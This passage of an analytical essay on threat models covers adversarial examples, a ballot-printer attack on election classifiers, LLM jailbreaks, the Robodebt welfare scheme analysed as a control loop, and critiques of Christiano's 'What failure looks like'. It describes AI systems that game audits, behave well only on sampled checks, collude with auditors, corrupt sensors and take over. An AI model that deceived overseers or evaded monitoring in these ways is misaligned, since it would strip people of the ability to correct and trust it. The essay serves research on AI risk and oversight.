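Researchers still use the formal problem, but they make more modest claims about it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines adversarial examples by a norm and a radius ε, but cautions that this is not a complete theory of what looks similar to people. Some researchers can now prove that no change below a given ε will alter a classifier's answer on a particular input. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that research on such proofs does not fit the needs of security well and may even harm security.

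Elections may have the kind of attacker that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) consider someone who compromises a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the blank bubble beside one candidate's name, so that a machine learning classifier reads it as filled. This attacker does need the change to be subtle, because voters look at their ballots. Suppose one candidate leads by 50 per cent to 48, and the other 2 per cent of voters leave the race blank. By the team's formula, tampering with just under 4 per cent of ballots would erase the expected lead. This assumes that the noise always works and that officials discard ballots that appear to have two bubbles filled.

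Having a specific attacker in mind also gave the researchers a reason to test on paper. In digital tests, the most effective attacks limited changes in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. After the team printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples, the best attacks used ℓ2 or ℓ1 (the sum of all the changes), depending on the classifier. An election office could also respond to this threat without changing the classifier, by securing the printing companies, which are often small and lack strong cybersecurity teams. The threat remains hypothetical, since the researchers did not attack any model used in American elections.

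Research on language models has moved towards real attackers but become less precise. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They note that even the toy problem of small changes to an input remains largely unsolved after a decade.

Their clearest case is the jailbreak, text that gets past a language model's safeguards. With images, an attack succeeds if the change is small and the label is wrong. A jailbreak succeeds if the output is "harmful", which has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the output, but that model makes mistakes and attackers may be able to fool it. There is also no equivalent of ε, since almost any text is allowed. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other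 researchers may not be able to repeat a result.

Rando and colleagues consider the reply that these problems look harder because researchers have finally started working on real security. They accept both attack demonstrations and scientific research, but want each paper to state its purpose. They think demonstrating an attack on a loosely defined problem is worthwhile when the potential harm is clear and immediate, but for scientific understanding they recommend a narrow formal problem on which people can measure progress. Gilmer and colleagues asked for much the same separation in 2018.

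The standard rules were precise but not concrete. They specified the decision, the permitted changes and the measure of success, but not the attacker, and a more exact value of ε could not have fixed that. A slow failure may have no attacker. For such cases, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, recommends describing the operating conditions "without inventing an attacker". The description would cover how the environment varies, when someone updates the model, how far ahead the system plans and how severe a mistake would be. For a system that makes decisions about people, the deployer largely determines those conditions.

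## Robodebt: a slow failure with a known deployer and known failed corrections

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their earnings. It wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. The computers mostly did what their designers intended, and no outsider attacked the system.

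Robodebt is unusually well documented for a failure of this kind. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to the preface and overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Robodebt used simple automation, not machine learning. A computer matched two sets of records, divided one number by another and compared the results. The case is useful for thinking about AI because of how the organisation running the system behaved. It received a warning before launch and took five years to act on it.

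### How averaging created debts

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law on benefits. Under that law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office held only what employers had reported, which was often a single total for the year. Human Services spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

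In an invented example, a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or $2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, lives on benefits for the second half and correctly reports that she is earning nothing, so she owes nothing. But the computer spreads the $26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 of income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or $13,000 in total. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by $450 each fortnight, which makes a debt of $5,850. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty could raise that to $6,435.

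Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It gives the wrong answer when earnings are irregular, and people often claim benefits because their earnings have stopped. Officials had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and some other evidence.

Previously, the department had treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to disprove the figures online. Some had to account for earnings from five years before, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Anyone who had moved house might never see the letter. If nobody replied, the computer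 averaged the person's income and raised a debt. People who logged in and truthfully confirmed their total income for the year could also get a false debt, because nobody warned them that the computer would average it.

In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Jonathan Beach (2026) wrote that the government had unlawfully raised at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them.

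### Five chances to stop it

Before the scheme existed, Social Services' in-house lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and its policy staff added that the amounts could be wrong. The Law Society Journal dates the legal advice to November 2014. Human Services also had a 2014 analysis, which found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released.

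In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. The Minister for Social Services agreed on 20 February that officials should develop the scheme. By 3 March, they had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March.

The lawyers could advise on the proposal but not block it, and Human Services controlled much of the wording that Cabinet saw. Changing the law would have altered people's entitlements retrospectively, which the Royal Commission expected Parliament and the public to oppose. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one Human Services official engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services staff while they prepared the proposal. Averaging ended five years after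 the lawyers' warning.

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because an average was not enough evidence for a debt. Other decisions set aside debts on similar grounds. The tribunal had identified the central flaw 32 months before the government stopped using averaging.

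Each ruling settled only one person's case, although the law required officials to give due regard to relevant decisions. Human Services could have taken the legal question to the tribunal's higher level. Instead, it recalculated the successful claimant's debt from other evidence and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so later claimants had difficulty finding arguments that had succeeded. Claimants also had to work out what had gone wrong from debt notices that gave no explanation.

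The rulings eventually received attention inside government. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, published a legal critique in April 2018. The critique and a decision that drew on it led Social Services to consult an outside law firm, which advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible. Officials left the advice as a draft and did not act on it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began looking into the scheme in early 2017, including whether it was lawful. In February his office asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department withheld its 2014 advice and sent a new opinion, which accepted averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When his staff pressed, the department sent the 2014 advice but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns.

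By 1 March 2017 the Ombudsman had the original warning and an excuse that the Royal Commission thought made no sense. He still concluded in his April report that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers and officials then used the report as proof of legality against journalists, academics and a Senate committee, so the investigation protected the scheme. The Ombudsman raised the question of legality again in 2018, but Human Services talked him out of mentioning it in his 2019 report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled the 2017 investigation. It cleared four of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

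In December 2016 and January 2017, before the Ombudsman reported, newspapers ran stories about plainly wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the responsible minister in December 2016 to explain how averaging produced errors. A compliance officer had raised concerns inside the department in early 2016 and wrote to its head in January 2017.

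The publicity led Human Services to suspend averaging for some reviews from February to August 2017, change the online system and add a manual step before anyone could raise a debt by averaging, but the averaging rule stayed the same. The government also attacked its critics, and the Royal Commission called one minister's use of recipients' information in the media an abuse of power. The department hired consultants from PricewaterhouseCoopers but never took delivery of their critical report.

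People who complained could show that particular debts were wrong, but they had not seen the legal advice and had no power to stop the scheme. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017. According to the Australian Government's response to the inquiry, Human Services carried out 220,439 reviews in the phase before 2017 and 928,751 in the two later phases, so about 81 per cent of the reviews came after the problem was public.

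Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, government lawyers warned Human Services in March that averaging had no statutory basis. The department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case, rather than defend its method and get a ruling. It had also recalculated after losing at the tribunal, but this time it followed the lawyers' suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. He advised in September that averages could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone, and it settled the second case with a court declaration to the same effect.

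The court could bind the government, which nobody earlier in the sequence could do. The prospect of a judgment was enough to make the government concede without a contested trial, about eight months after the March warning.

Repairing the damage has taken much longer. In 2020 the government promised refunds and cancelled the remaining debts, and in 2021 the court approved a class action settlement of about $112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that supported a stronger claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the court approved the deal, including $475 million in compensation, on 23 June 2026. The New Daily (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the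 government of more than $2.4 billion, whereas the original budget package was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. Beach cites an estimate that the last individual claims will be paid by the end of July 2028.

Two officials deliberately misled people, but neither was found to have set out to create false debts, as a threat actor would have. The Royal Commission describes a drive for savings that put staff under pressure to get the measure through. Even so, the case was only partly structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of whether changing one agent's behaviour would have reduced the risk, because an honest answer to the Ombudsman might have ended the scheme in 2017.

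### The scheme as a control loop

Safety engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyse failures in which every part works as designed. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method's four steps and adapts them to AI.

An analyst first lists the losses, which are harms that people want to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. In Robodebt, people paid money they did not owe, and some lost their health or their lives. The hazard was that the department had debts on its books with no evidence that anyone owed them. The department could still have cancelled those debts before collecting them.

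The second step is to draw the control structure. A controller sends commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which represents how the process works. If the model is wrong, the commands can be harmful even when all the equipment works.

Robodebt had three such loops, one inside another. In the innermost, the computer was the controller. Its control action was to raise a debt, and its feedback was whatever the recipient entered online. It was built to treat silence as agreement with the tax office's figure. In the middle loop, senior officials controlled the computer. They could change its rules or switch it off, and they learned about its performance from staff reports, complaints and tribunal losses. They assumed that a mismatch in the records meant someone had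 been overpaid. In the outer loop, ministers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Federal Court had different powers over the department, but much of their feedback came from the department itself.

The 2015 pilots show how feedback failed in the first two loops. Human Services tried the process on 1,000 people and then on another 1,600. About 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Many had probably never seen the letter, so silence was poor evidence of agreement. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it. The designers also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, to push people online. This saved staff time but removed one way the department might have heard about its mistakes.

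In the third step, the analyst looks for four kinds of unsafe control action, and Robodebt had all of them. The department raised debts when it should not have. It failed to stop averaging after the tribunal's ruling in March 2017, and it eventually stopped too late for most of the people affected. The partial suspension in 2017 was the right action but did not last long enough.

The last step is to explain why each of these happened. Some causes were ordinary bugs. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. Fixing every bug would still have left the averaging rule in place, because it was working as designed.

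### Applying the method to AI systems

Barrett and colleagues study one basic arrangement, in which people oversee a process that includes a deployed AI system. They list ways AI could make each part of this oversight loop fail, and several of these failures have a counterpart in Robodebt.

| Part of the loop | Examples of factors in AI systems | Closest event in Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's rules | Safety limits are missing or vague, or people relax them too soon. People depend on the system too much to switch it off. | The government had already counted on the savings |
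| Controller's picture of the process | People are wrong about the AI's goals or abilities, or about how it behaves when conditions change | Officials took a mismatch in the records for an overpayment |
| Controlled process | The AI ignores commands that conflict with its goals | None |
| Commands and feedback | The AI hides what it is doing, or commands arrive late | The brief on the pilots did not go to the department's head |

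Dependence is the factor that most closely matches Robodebt. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should restrict a system but won't, because their organisation needs the revenue or they have staked their reputations on the system. According to the Royal Commission, Human Services was so focused on the promised savings that stopping was never an option. The factors involving deceptive AI have no precedent here, because people concealed information in Robodebt but the scheme itself wasn't advanced enough to have goals or hide anything.

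Barrett and colleagues work through only one case study themselves, a hypothetical in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb threats. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the AI's flags with threats they learn about elsewhere.

Considering each step of the loop reveals quite specific possible failures. Staff might miscalculate the error rate from their samples and try to fix a system that was working. They might keep using a system they know makes mistakes because they have come to rely on it. An update could take so long to approve that the suspects have moved on to new code words. An AI whose training emphasised privacy might decline to flag chats that would identify someone. The most worrying possibility is an AI that can predict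 which chats staff will sample and behaves well only on those.

An analyst could design a test for most of these, but the evidence for the method is thin. Barrett and colleagues found their table straightforward to use, but they had written it themselves and did not compare it with other methods. They also cite Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert backdoors and found that STPA could reveal causes that less structured methods may miss. None of this shows that STPA has prevented a loss of control over AI.

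The part of the paper most relevant to slow failures is a short discussion of how control decays. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Barrett and colleagues explain that organisations become complacent when nothing has gone wrong, while the people in charge rely on an outdated picture of the process. Weaknesses build up until some event exposes several at once. They recommend regular audits, and checks whenever someone changes the system. In Robodebt, by contrast, the averaging rule was wrong from the first day, and correcting it was slow.

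The paper's scope also leaves out much of what went wrong in Australia, because Barrett and colleagues set aside managers and regulators above the human controller and people who deliberately subvert control. The tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Federal Court all belong to the layers above the controller. The published table would probably have led an analyst to ask about the unanswered letters in the pilots, but it would not have prompted a question about what Social Services was telling the Ombudsman. STPA can represent these upper layers, but nobody has yet written an equivalent table for them.

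### Was the description possible only afterwards?

Robodebt may set an unfair standard for accounts of future failures, because a failure is easier to describe after a ten-month inquiry with sworn testimony. One way to check is to ask when someone first had the information for each of the seven fields.

| Field | Robodebt | When the information existed |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Department of Human Services | June 2014, in an internal proposal |
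| Decision domain | Whether a recipient had been overpaid, and by how much | June 2014, in the same proposal |
| Asset | Benefits that people were legally entitled to | Before the scheme, in the law on benefits |
| Pathway | Mismatch, letter, no reply, averaging, debt, collection | Mid-2015, in the pilots |
| Failed correction | Legal advice, tribunal, Ombudsman, complaints and press | 2015 to 2019, but much of it secret until the Royal Commission |
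| Observable sign | Averaged debts that differ from those worked out by hand | 2014, in the department's analysis |
| Intervention point | The rule that an average alone could establish a debt | November 2014, in legal advice |

Officials could have filled in six of the seven rows by the middle of 2015, more than a year before the mass mailing began. They could not have filled in the seventh, the failed corrections, and even the lawyers who sued the government on the recipients' behalf still lacked many of the important documents when they settled in 2021.

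Having the information also doesn't guarantee recognising its importance. Governments presumably receive many cautious legal opinions about schemes that turn out well, and nobody has counted how often such warnings prove right. The 2014 legal advice was hedged. Overlooking the 95 per cent figure is harder to excuse, although it would include debts that were only slightly wrong. Robodebt alone can't provide a fair test, which would involve filling in the seven fields for several automated schemes at launch and then seeing which ones failed.

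Nobody in 2015 could have predicted that Social Services would give the Ombudsman a false explanation. But someone could have worked out that he would rely on the departments he was investigating for the information he needed to stop the scheme. Forecasters can identify a weakness like that without predicting who will exploit it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme built several of its 57 recommendations around such weaknesses. It recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. Social Services should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why not, the tribunal's successor should publish important first-level decisions, and heads of departments should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Each of these recommendations gives an identifiable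 party something to do. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented those on budget proposals and on responses to the Ombudsman. It is unknown whether the recommendations would catch the next scheme. Leveson's warning against fixing only the event that set off an accident applies here, since the next department may get around the safeguards in a different way.

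### A failure that a court could end

A more serious objection is that Robodebt may tell us nothing about permanent loss of control. Critics could reasonably class it as an ordinary social problem because ordinary institutions eventually dealt with it. Judges stayed independent, the government obeyed them, and the new government that voters elected in 2022 set up the Royal Commission. The most frightening scenarios of gradual failure involve a society where these checks no longer work.

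Robodebt shows that several corrections can fail together without anyone abolishing them. The tribunal kept issuing rulings and the Ombudsman kept investigating, but Human Services got around them by conceding individual cases without applying the rulings more widely, and officials withheld information. None of this required advanced technology. Anyone who assumes that courts and a free press will correct harmful automation should therefore expect the correction to take years, and most of the harm may come in the meantime.

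The court also had an unusually easy question to decide. Anyone with payslips and a calculator could show that an average did not match their real earnings, and the law specified which figure counted. A person flagged as a likely debtor by a machine learning system might have no comparable way to prove the result wrong, and lawyers might disagree about what counted as an error. A similar failure with a more complicated system could therefore last longer, even if the courts were just as strong.

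Robodebt did not weaken the Federal Court. Raising more debts did not make judges more dependent on Human Services or recipients less able to sue. For loss of control to be permanent, the spread of automation would have to damage the institutions that could otherwise reverse it, for instance by making a court rely on the system it is supposed to judge. That did not happen in Robodebt, so anyone who predicts it needs evidence from elsewhere.

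## Christiano's "What failure looks like"

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells the best-known story of slow failure, in which automation gradually weakens every institution that might correct it. Robodebt, by contrast, left the courts able to stop it. Christiano offered his story as a more realistic alternative to the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful, malicious system takes its makers by surprise.

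Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, assumes that his field fails to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. He also assumes that AI improves gradually enough for many organisations to adopt it before anything goes badly wrong.

### Part I, step by step

Part I starts by distinguishing goals that people can measure from goals they can't. Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for a message that should persuade him. Neither technique will help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because trial and error needs a quick, clear score and this question doesn't have one. Christiano gives several similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and increasing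 someone's wealth on paper versus increasing their real control over resources.

Organisations already favour goals they can measure. Machine learning strengthens that tendency because it lets them search a huge number of strategies for hitting a target. Human reasoning about what to aim for doesn't speed up in the same way, so it has less and less influence on what happens.

Institutions try to use this new power by choosing proxies for what they care about, but pursuing the proxies eventually stops serving those goals. Companies pursue profit as a proxy for value to consumers, and eventually they make it mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Legislators pass laws that only seem to solve problems, and advisers manipulate investors into believing that their money is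 changing the world.

For a while people notice these problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. The story depends most on what happens when society becomes too complex for people to work out how to repair the proxies. They hand that job to machine learning as well, and the systems doing the repairs also pursue something measurable. Eventually any large reform meets opposition from millions of systems whose targets it would hurt.

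In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Voters sense a problem but push for badly aimed reforms, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, partly because people really are getting richer and partly because the AI systems' behaviour looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Human values end up as one weak influence among many.

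Part II of *What failure looks like* describes a more sudden failure. Developers keep whichever systems perform well in training, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because doing so gains it influence. Such systems stay useful until society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. Then, probably during a war, cyberattack or natural disaster, they stop cooperating and people lose control.

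### What Part I specifies

| Field | What Part I gives |
|---|---|
| Deployer | Kinds of organisation, such as companies, police forces and legislatures |
| Decision domain | Broad areas such as law enforcement, but no particular decisions |
| Asset | People's ability to steer society, and the goal behind each proxy |
| Pathway | Steps in order, without dates or thresholds |
| Failed correction | General reasons (complexity, competition, disagreement, opposition), but no particular court, audit or election |
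| Observable sign | None, and the usual indicators look good |
| Intervention point | Solving intent alignment in advance, but nothing for deployers to do |

Part I is much more specific than "society gradually loses control". It even gives reasons why correction fails, which many accounts of slow failure leave out. But the reasons are general. In Robodebt, an analyst could point out that the Ombudsman relied on information from the departments he was investigating. Part I has no comparable detail about how any one institution would fail.

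A more serious gap is that Christiano gives no observable sign of this failure. If he is right, reported crime will fall and reported satisfaction will rise, but both would also happen if AI were making life better. A reader could infer that independent measures of the same thing should start to disagree, but Christiano doesn't say which measures or by how much.

Christiano also doesn't tell deployers what to do. He explained in the comments that he focused on this period because it contains the last moments when anyone could prevent disaster, but a police chief or regulator who read the post would not know how to act in those moments. His aim, though, was to show what happens if alignment research fails, and researchers who read the post could work on alignment. He may also have avoided detail because, as he wrote in Part II, any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

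### Too vague, or wrong?

The bluntest complaint about vagueness came from Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, and concerned Part II. He returned to the post for examples to quote and found it "all very vague". Christiano had written that some automated systems "go off the rails" after a local shock and set off further failures. Ngo couldn't tell what those systems would be doing, which shocks society could recover from, or whether AI would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure. He lowered his estimate of how likely the scenario was.

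A story's lack of detail can be a reason to doubt it. Leaving out detail can't make a story less probable, but if nobody can describe a single version that holds together, there may not be one. Rohin Shah agreed that the post was light on concrete details but still found it more compelling than most. He thought other writers tended to describe a world that ignores the danger, while Christiano described one that might actually come about.

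Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Part I was about a future catastrophe or current events. He thought society had been losing its ability to pursue anything unmeasurable since well before machine learning, and that machine learning was already making this much worse. Tobias Baumann also thought the problems were old, but he was less worried because people have usually limited the damage from organisations chasing what they can measure. He asked why AI would make things worse. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of trying things and doing more of what works, which favours measurable goals. He agreed that more advanced AI need not have this bias.

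Carl Shulman objected that readers couldn't tell how the story ended. An article in Vox had given the impression that Christiano's scenarios involved no robot armies, whereas Shulman took them to end with AI systems controlling all the military force that mattered. Christiano accepted that he had miscommunicated the end state. He added that Part I was misleading about time, because he expected a takeover to follow it perhaps within about a year. If Christiano's timing is right, institutions as slow as Australia's, which took five years to act on a warning about dividing an annual income by 26, would have no chance to respond. A reader of the original post could easily have missed how short the time would be.

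Other commenters understood the story but doubted it. Shulman thought its middle stage was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align other systems and undo earlier damage, and people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose almost everything. Shah expected AI to improve human reasoning, which Part I seems to treat as fixed. Jan Kulveit suggested that human values might combine easily measured goals with complex models of the world, in which case proxies could capture them.

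Wei Dai doubted that any single story could cover most of the risk. He also worried that a vivid story would make readers forget the other dangers, a problem that more detail would make worse.

Donald Hobson gave the most concrete argument, using the example of an AI system that has to reduce crime and learns to make the crime report form longer. Fewer people fill it in and the figures improve, but somebody soon realises why. Hobson argued that engineers would have to catch and patch such tricks many times before the system found one that nobody noticed, and that each scandal would make other organisations slower to adopt such systems.

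The fullest critique is Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), which argues that such an exceptional claim needs more support than half a blog post and one follow-up. Ngo argued that people generally gain more from a new technology than they lose, and tend to restrict uses that do great harm. He couldn't see what would make police departments give AI systems enough power to deceive and coerce the public. The pressure to optimise seemed weak to him, because voters barely scrutinise laws and public opinion has little power to change the police. He also asked how a law enforcement AI would prevent surveys from exposing its failures. If it deliberately suppressed the surveys, it would be a scheming AI of the familiar kind, and explaining the failure would not require a separate theory about measurement.

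Christiano replied that he had never meant to describe narrow systems. After a long exchange, Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it. So Ngo, an expert, had written a detailed rebuttal of a claim Christiano wasn't making. The story's vagueness made it harder even to find out whether it was wrong.

Part of the disagreement between Ngo and Christiano became precise enough to investigate. Training an AI system takes a great deal of feedback, so developers can put few resources into each piece. They can put far more into checking a system that is already in use, and Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines studying the most powerful ones. He argued that a system would not learn to game these intensive checks if nobody had trained it on them. Christiano expected less of a difference between the two kinds of feedback. He argued that developers will look for training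 methods that produce good results on the intensive checks, and might collect 10,000 past examples of year-long plans to train on. Neither had data to settle the matter.

### Clarke's mechanisms and Christiano's second story

The follow-up that Ngo mentioned is Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020). Clarke found Part I vaguer than Part II, and asks why people couldn't simply reverse the situation once they saw it going wrong.

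Several things could delay a response. An organisation that gives up AI while its competitors keep it will fall behind, so nobody wants to stop alone. Those who profit from the systems will lobby against regulation. People may also honestly disagree about whether there is a problem, because the successes show up in statistics while the harm is often just a vague sense that life could be better.

A delay could become permanent if society grew as dependent on AI as it is on electricity, especially if it had closed the schools that train human doctors and lawyers. The AI systems might also oppose correction, which they could do without a grand plan by keeping the figures so good that nobody looked further. More general systems might cut funding for rival research or undermine leading reformers.

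Clarke's police example describes the incentives of one decision-maker, a police chief. Some American police departments use crime prediction software that is biased against people of colour. A chief who recognises the problem may still keep the software, because dropping it would probably raise the reported crime rate and hurt the chief's career. Shah questioned whether this was a clear case of short-term thinking, since people might on reflection prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with biased officers. Clarke accepted the point, but added that using such algorithms now might entrench them.

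Clarke thinks the closest historical comparison is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade also made the Māori better off at first. Around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. The British later broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars, and by 1872 they had substantial influence over the country's future.

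Clarke also discusses climate change and the spread of farming. Farming may have made people less healthy, but communities that had grown because of it could no longer return to hunting and gathering. These cases show that the mechanisms are real, but not how often they prevail, because Clarke chose cases in which they did. Clarke suggests looking for cases in which they didn't. The New Zealand comparison is also imperfect because the settlers had their own goals from the beginning, which makes them more like the influence-seekers of Part II than like software that lowers a crime figure.

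It is also unclear how bad the outcome would be. Clarke lists possibilities ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, but in which humanity makes less use of the universe than it could have. So two people could both believe Part I and disagree about whether it describes a catastrophe.

Christiano posted a second, much more detailed story in 2021, after Andrew Critch published a similar one about automated companies. He didn't present his version as his best guess. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected.

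In this scenario, AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons, and people can judge them only by results. The early failures are easy to recognise. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings that don't exist. In a war game, the drones defending a city let the enemy take it as long as the drones can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine.

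People respond sensibly by installing more sensors, auditing the auditors and penalising AI systems for fraud that comes to light later. These steps work for some time, but each relies on something people already know how to measure, and inventing better ways to measure takes human understanding, which can't keep up. People also train AI systems to look for hidden dangers. Some always report that all is well, while others always raise an alarm that no human can check, and people stop listening to both. In the end, machines take over the sensors and make them show good results, and humans are dead or powerless.

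The second story has a clear ending, which Shulman had wanted, and a series of early warning signs. It also explains more precisely why correction fails: people can no longer tell true alarms from false ones. Researchers could study that step now by hiding real faults in a complicated system and testing whether people with AI assistants can tell real warnings from invented ones. The story still has few points where people could intervene. For quite a while they could shut everything down, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

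The idea still has a mixed reception. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likens a threat model in *Gradual Disempowerment* to Christiano's "whimper", though perhaps with better-aligned AI, and judges that model maybe plausible but not convincing.

### Rewriting the crime example

Christiano contrasts reported crime with actual crime in a single line. The following invented case expands that line into a threat model.

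A city police department uses a machine learning system to divide patrols between two districts, North and South, and trains it to reduce reported crime. Each district has 50,000 households and 10,000 crimes a year, half of which victims report. The system learns by trial and error that reports fall when it moves patrols from South to North. The extra patrols deter some crime in North. Crime rises in South, but officers there now take so long to arrive that many victims stop calling, and the share of crimes they report drops to 35 per cent.

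| District | Crimes before | Crimes after | Reports before | Reports after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| South | 10,000 | 12,000 | 5,000 | 4,200 |
| Whole city | 20,000 | 21,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 |

Reported crime has fallen by 13 per cent while actual crime has risen by 5 per cent. This partly answers Ngo's challenge, because the system followed a pattern it found in the data and did not plan to deceive anyone.

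The city also surveys 1,000 households in each district every year, asking whether they have suffered a crime, reported or not. If every crime affects a different household, the citywide share of households that are victims rises from 20 to 21 per cent. The standard error of that change, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is about 1.3 percentage points, so the rise looks like noise. In South the share rises by 4 points, from 20 to 24 per cent. That is about twice the standard error of 1.9 points, and it ought to worry anyone who sees it. But the city publishes only the citywide figure. The police chief could ask for the district results, but the mayor will use reported crime to decide whether to reappoint the chief.

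Something similar has happened without AI. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and the results affect officers' pay and promotion. Officers learned to under-report crime. Clarke cites figures from New York in which reported crime fell by 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 per cent.

In the rewritten case, the share of crimes that victims report is an observable sign. It falls from 50 to 41 per cent across the city, and the survey could track it by asking victims whether they called the police.

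It also suggests an experiment in a simulated city, where researchers would know the true number of crimes. They could have a simple scheduling rule, a modest machine learning system and a powerful one each direct the same patrols. If Part I is right, the gap between reported and actual crime should widen as the systems get better at reducing reports. A constant gap would count against Christiano's claim, at least for patrols. A real department could then try the system in randomly chosen precincts and compare survey results there with those from the other precincts.

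The city council could immediately adopt a rule requiring the survey office to publish results by district, and requiring the department to return to its old patrol schedule if the share of crimes reported in any district falls by more than 10 points. By Ngo's argument, the department should keep the survey results out of the system's training data. But Christiano's reply still applies, because if the department tries dozens of systems and keeps the one with the best survey results, the survey becomes another target.

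This much detail makes the case less general. It covers one decision in one city, and a single council vote could fix the problem. Mowshowitz and Baumann could fairly call it an old problem that now involves new software. The case also covers only the early part of Christiano's story, when people can still correct their proxies.

An author covering the later part would have to explain why the council's rule stops working. Perhaps the survey office starts using machine learning to choose which households to contact, and the council judges the office by its response rate. The system might then learn to avoid people who have given up on public authorities, including the victims in South who no longer call the police. Researchers could test that too, but a whole society would become unable to correct its course only if many such failures happened in many institutions at once.

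## Critch's production web: must an actor be named?

The rewritten crime example depends on one police department and one decision. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks focusing on a particular actor can mislead, because the same disaster could happen through a different department, company or country. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is the strongest reply to people who want slow-failure stories to identify specific actors.

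### The story in order

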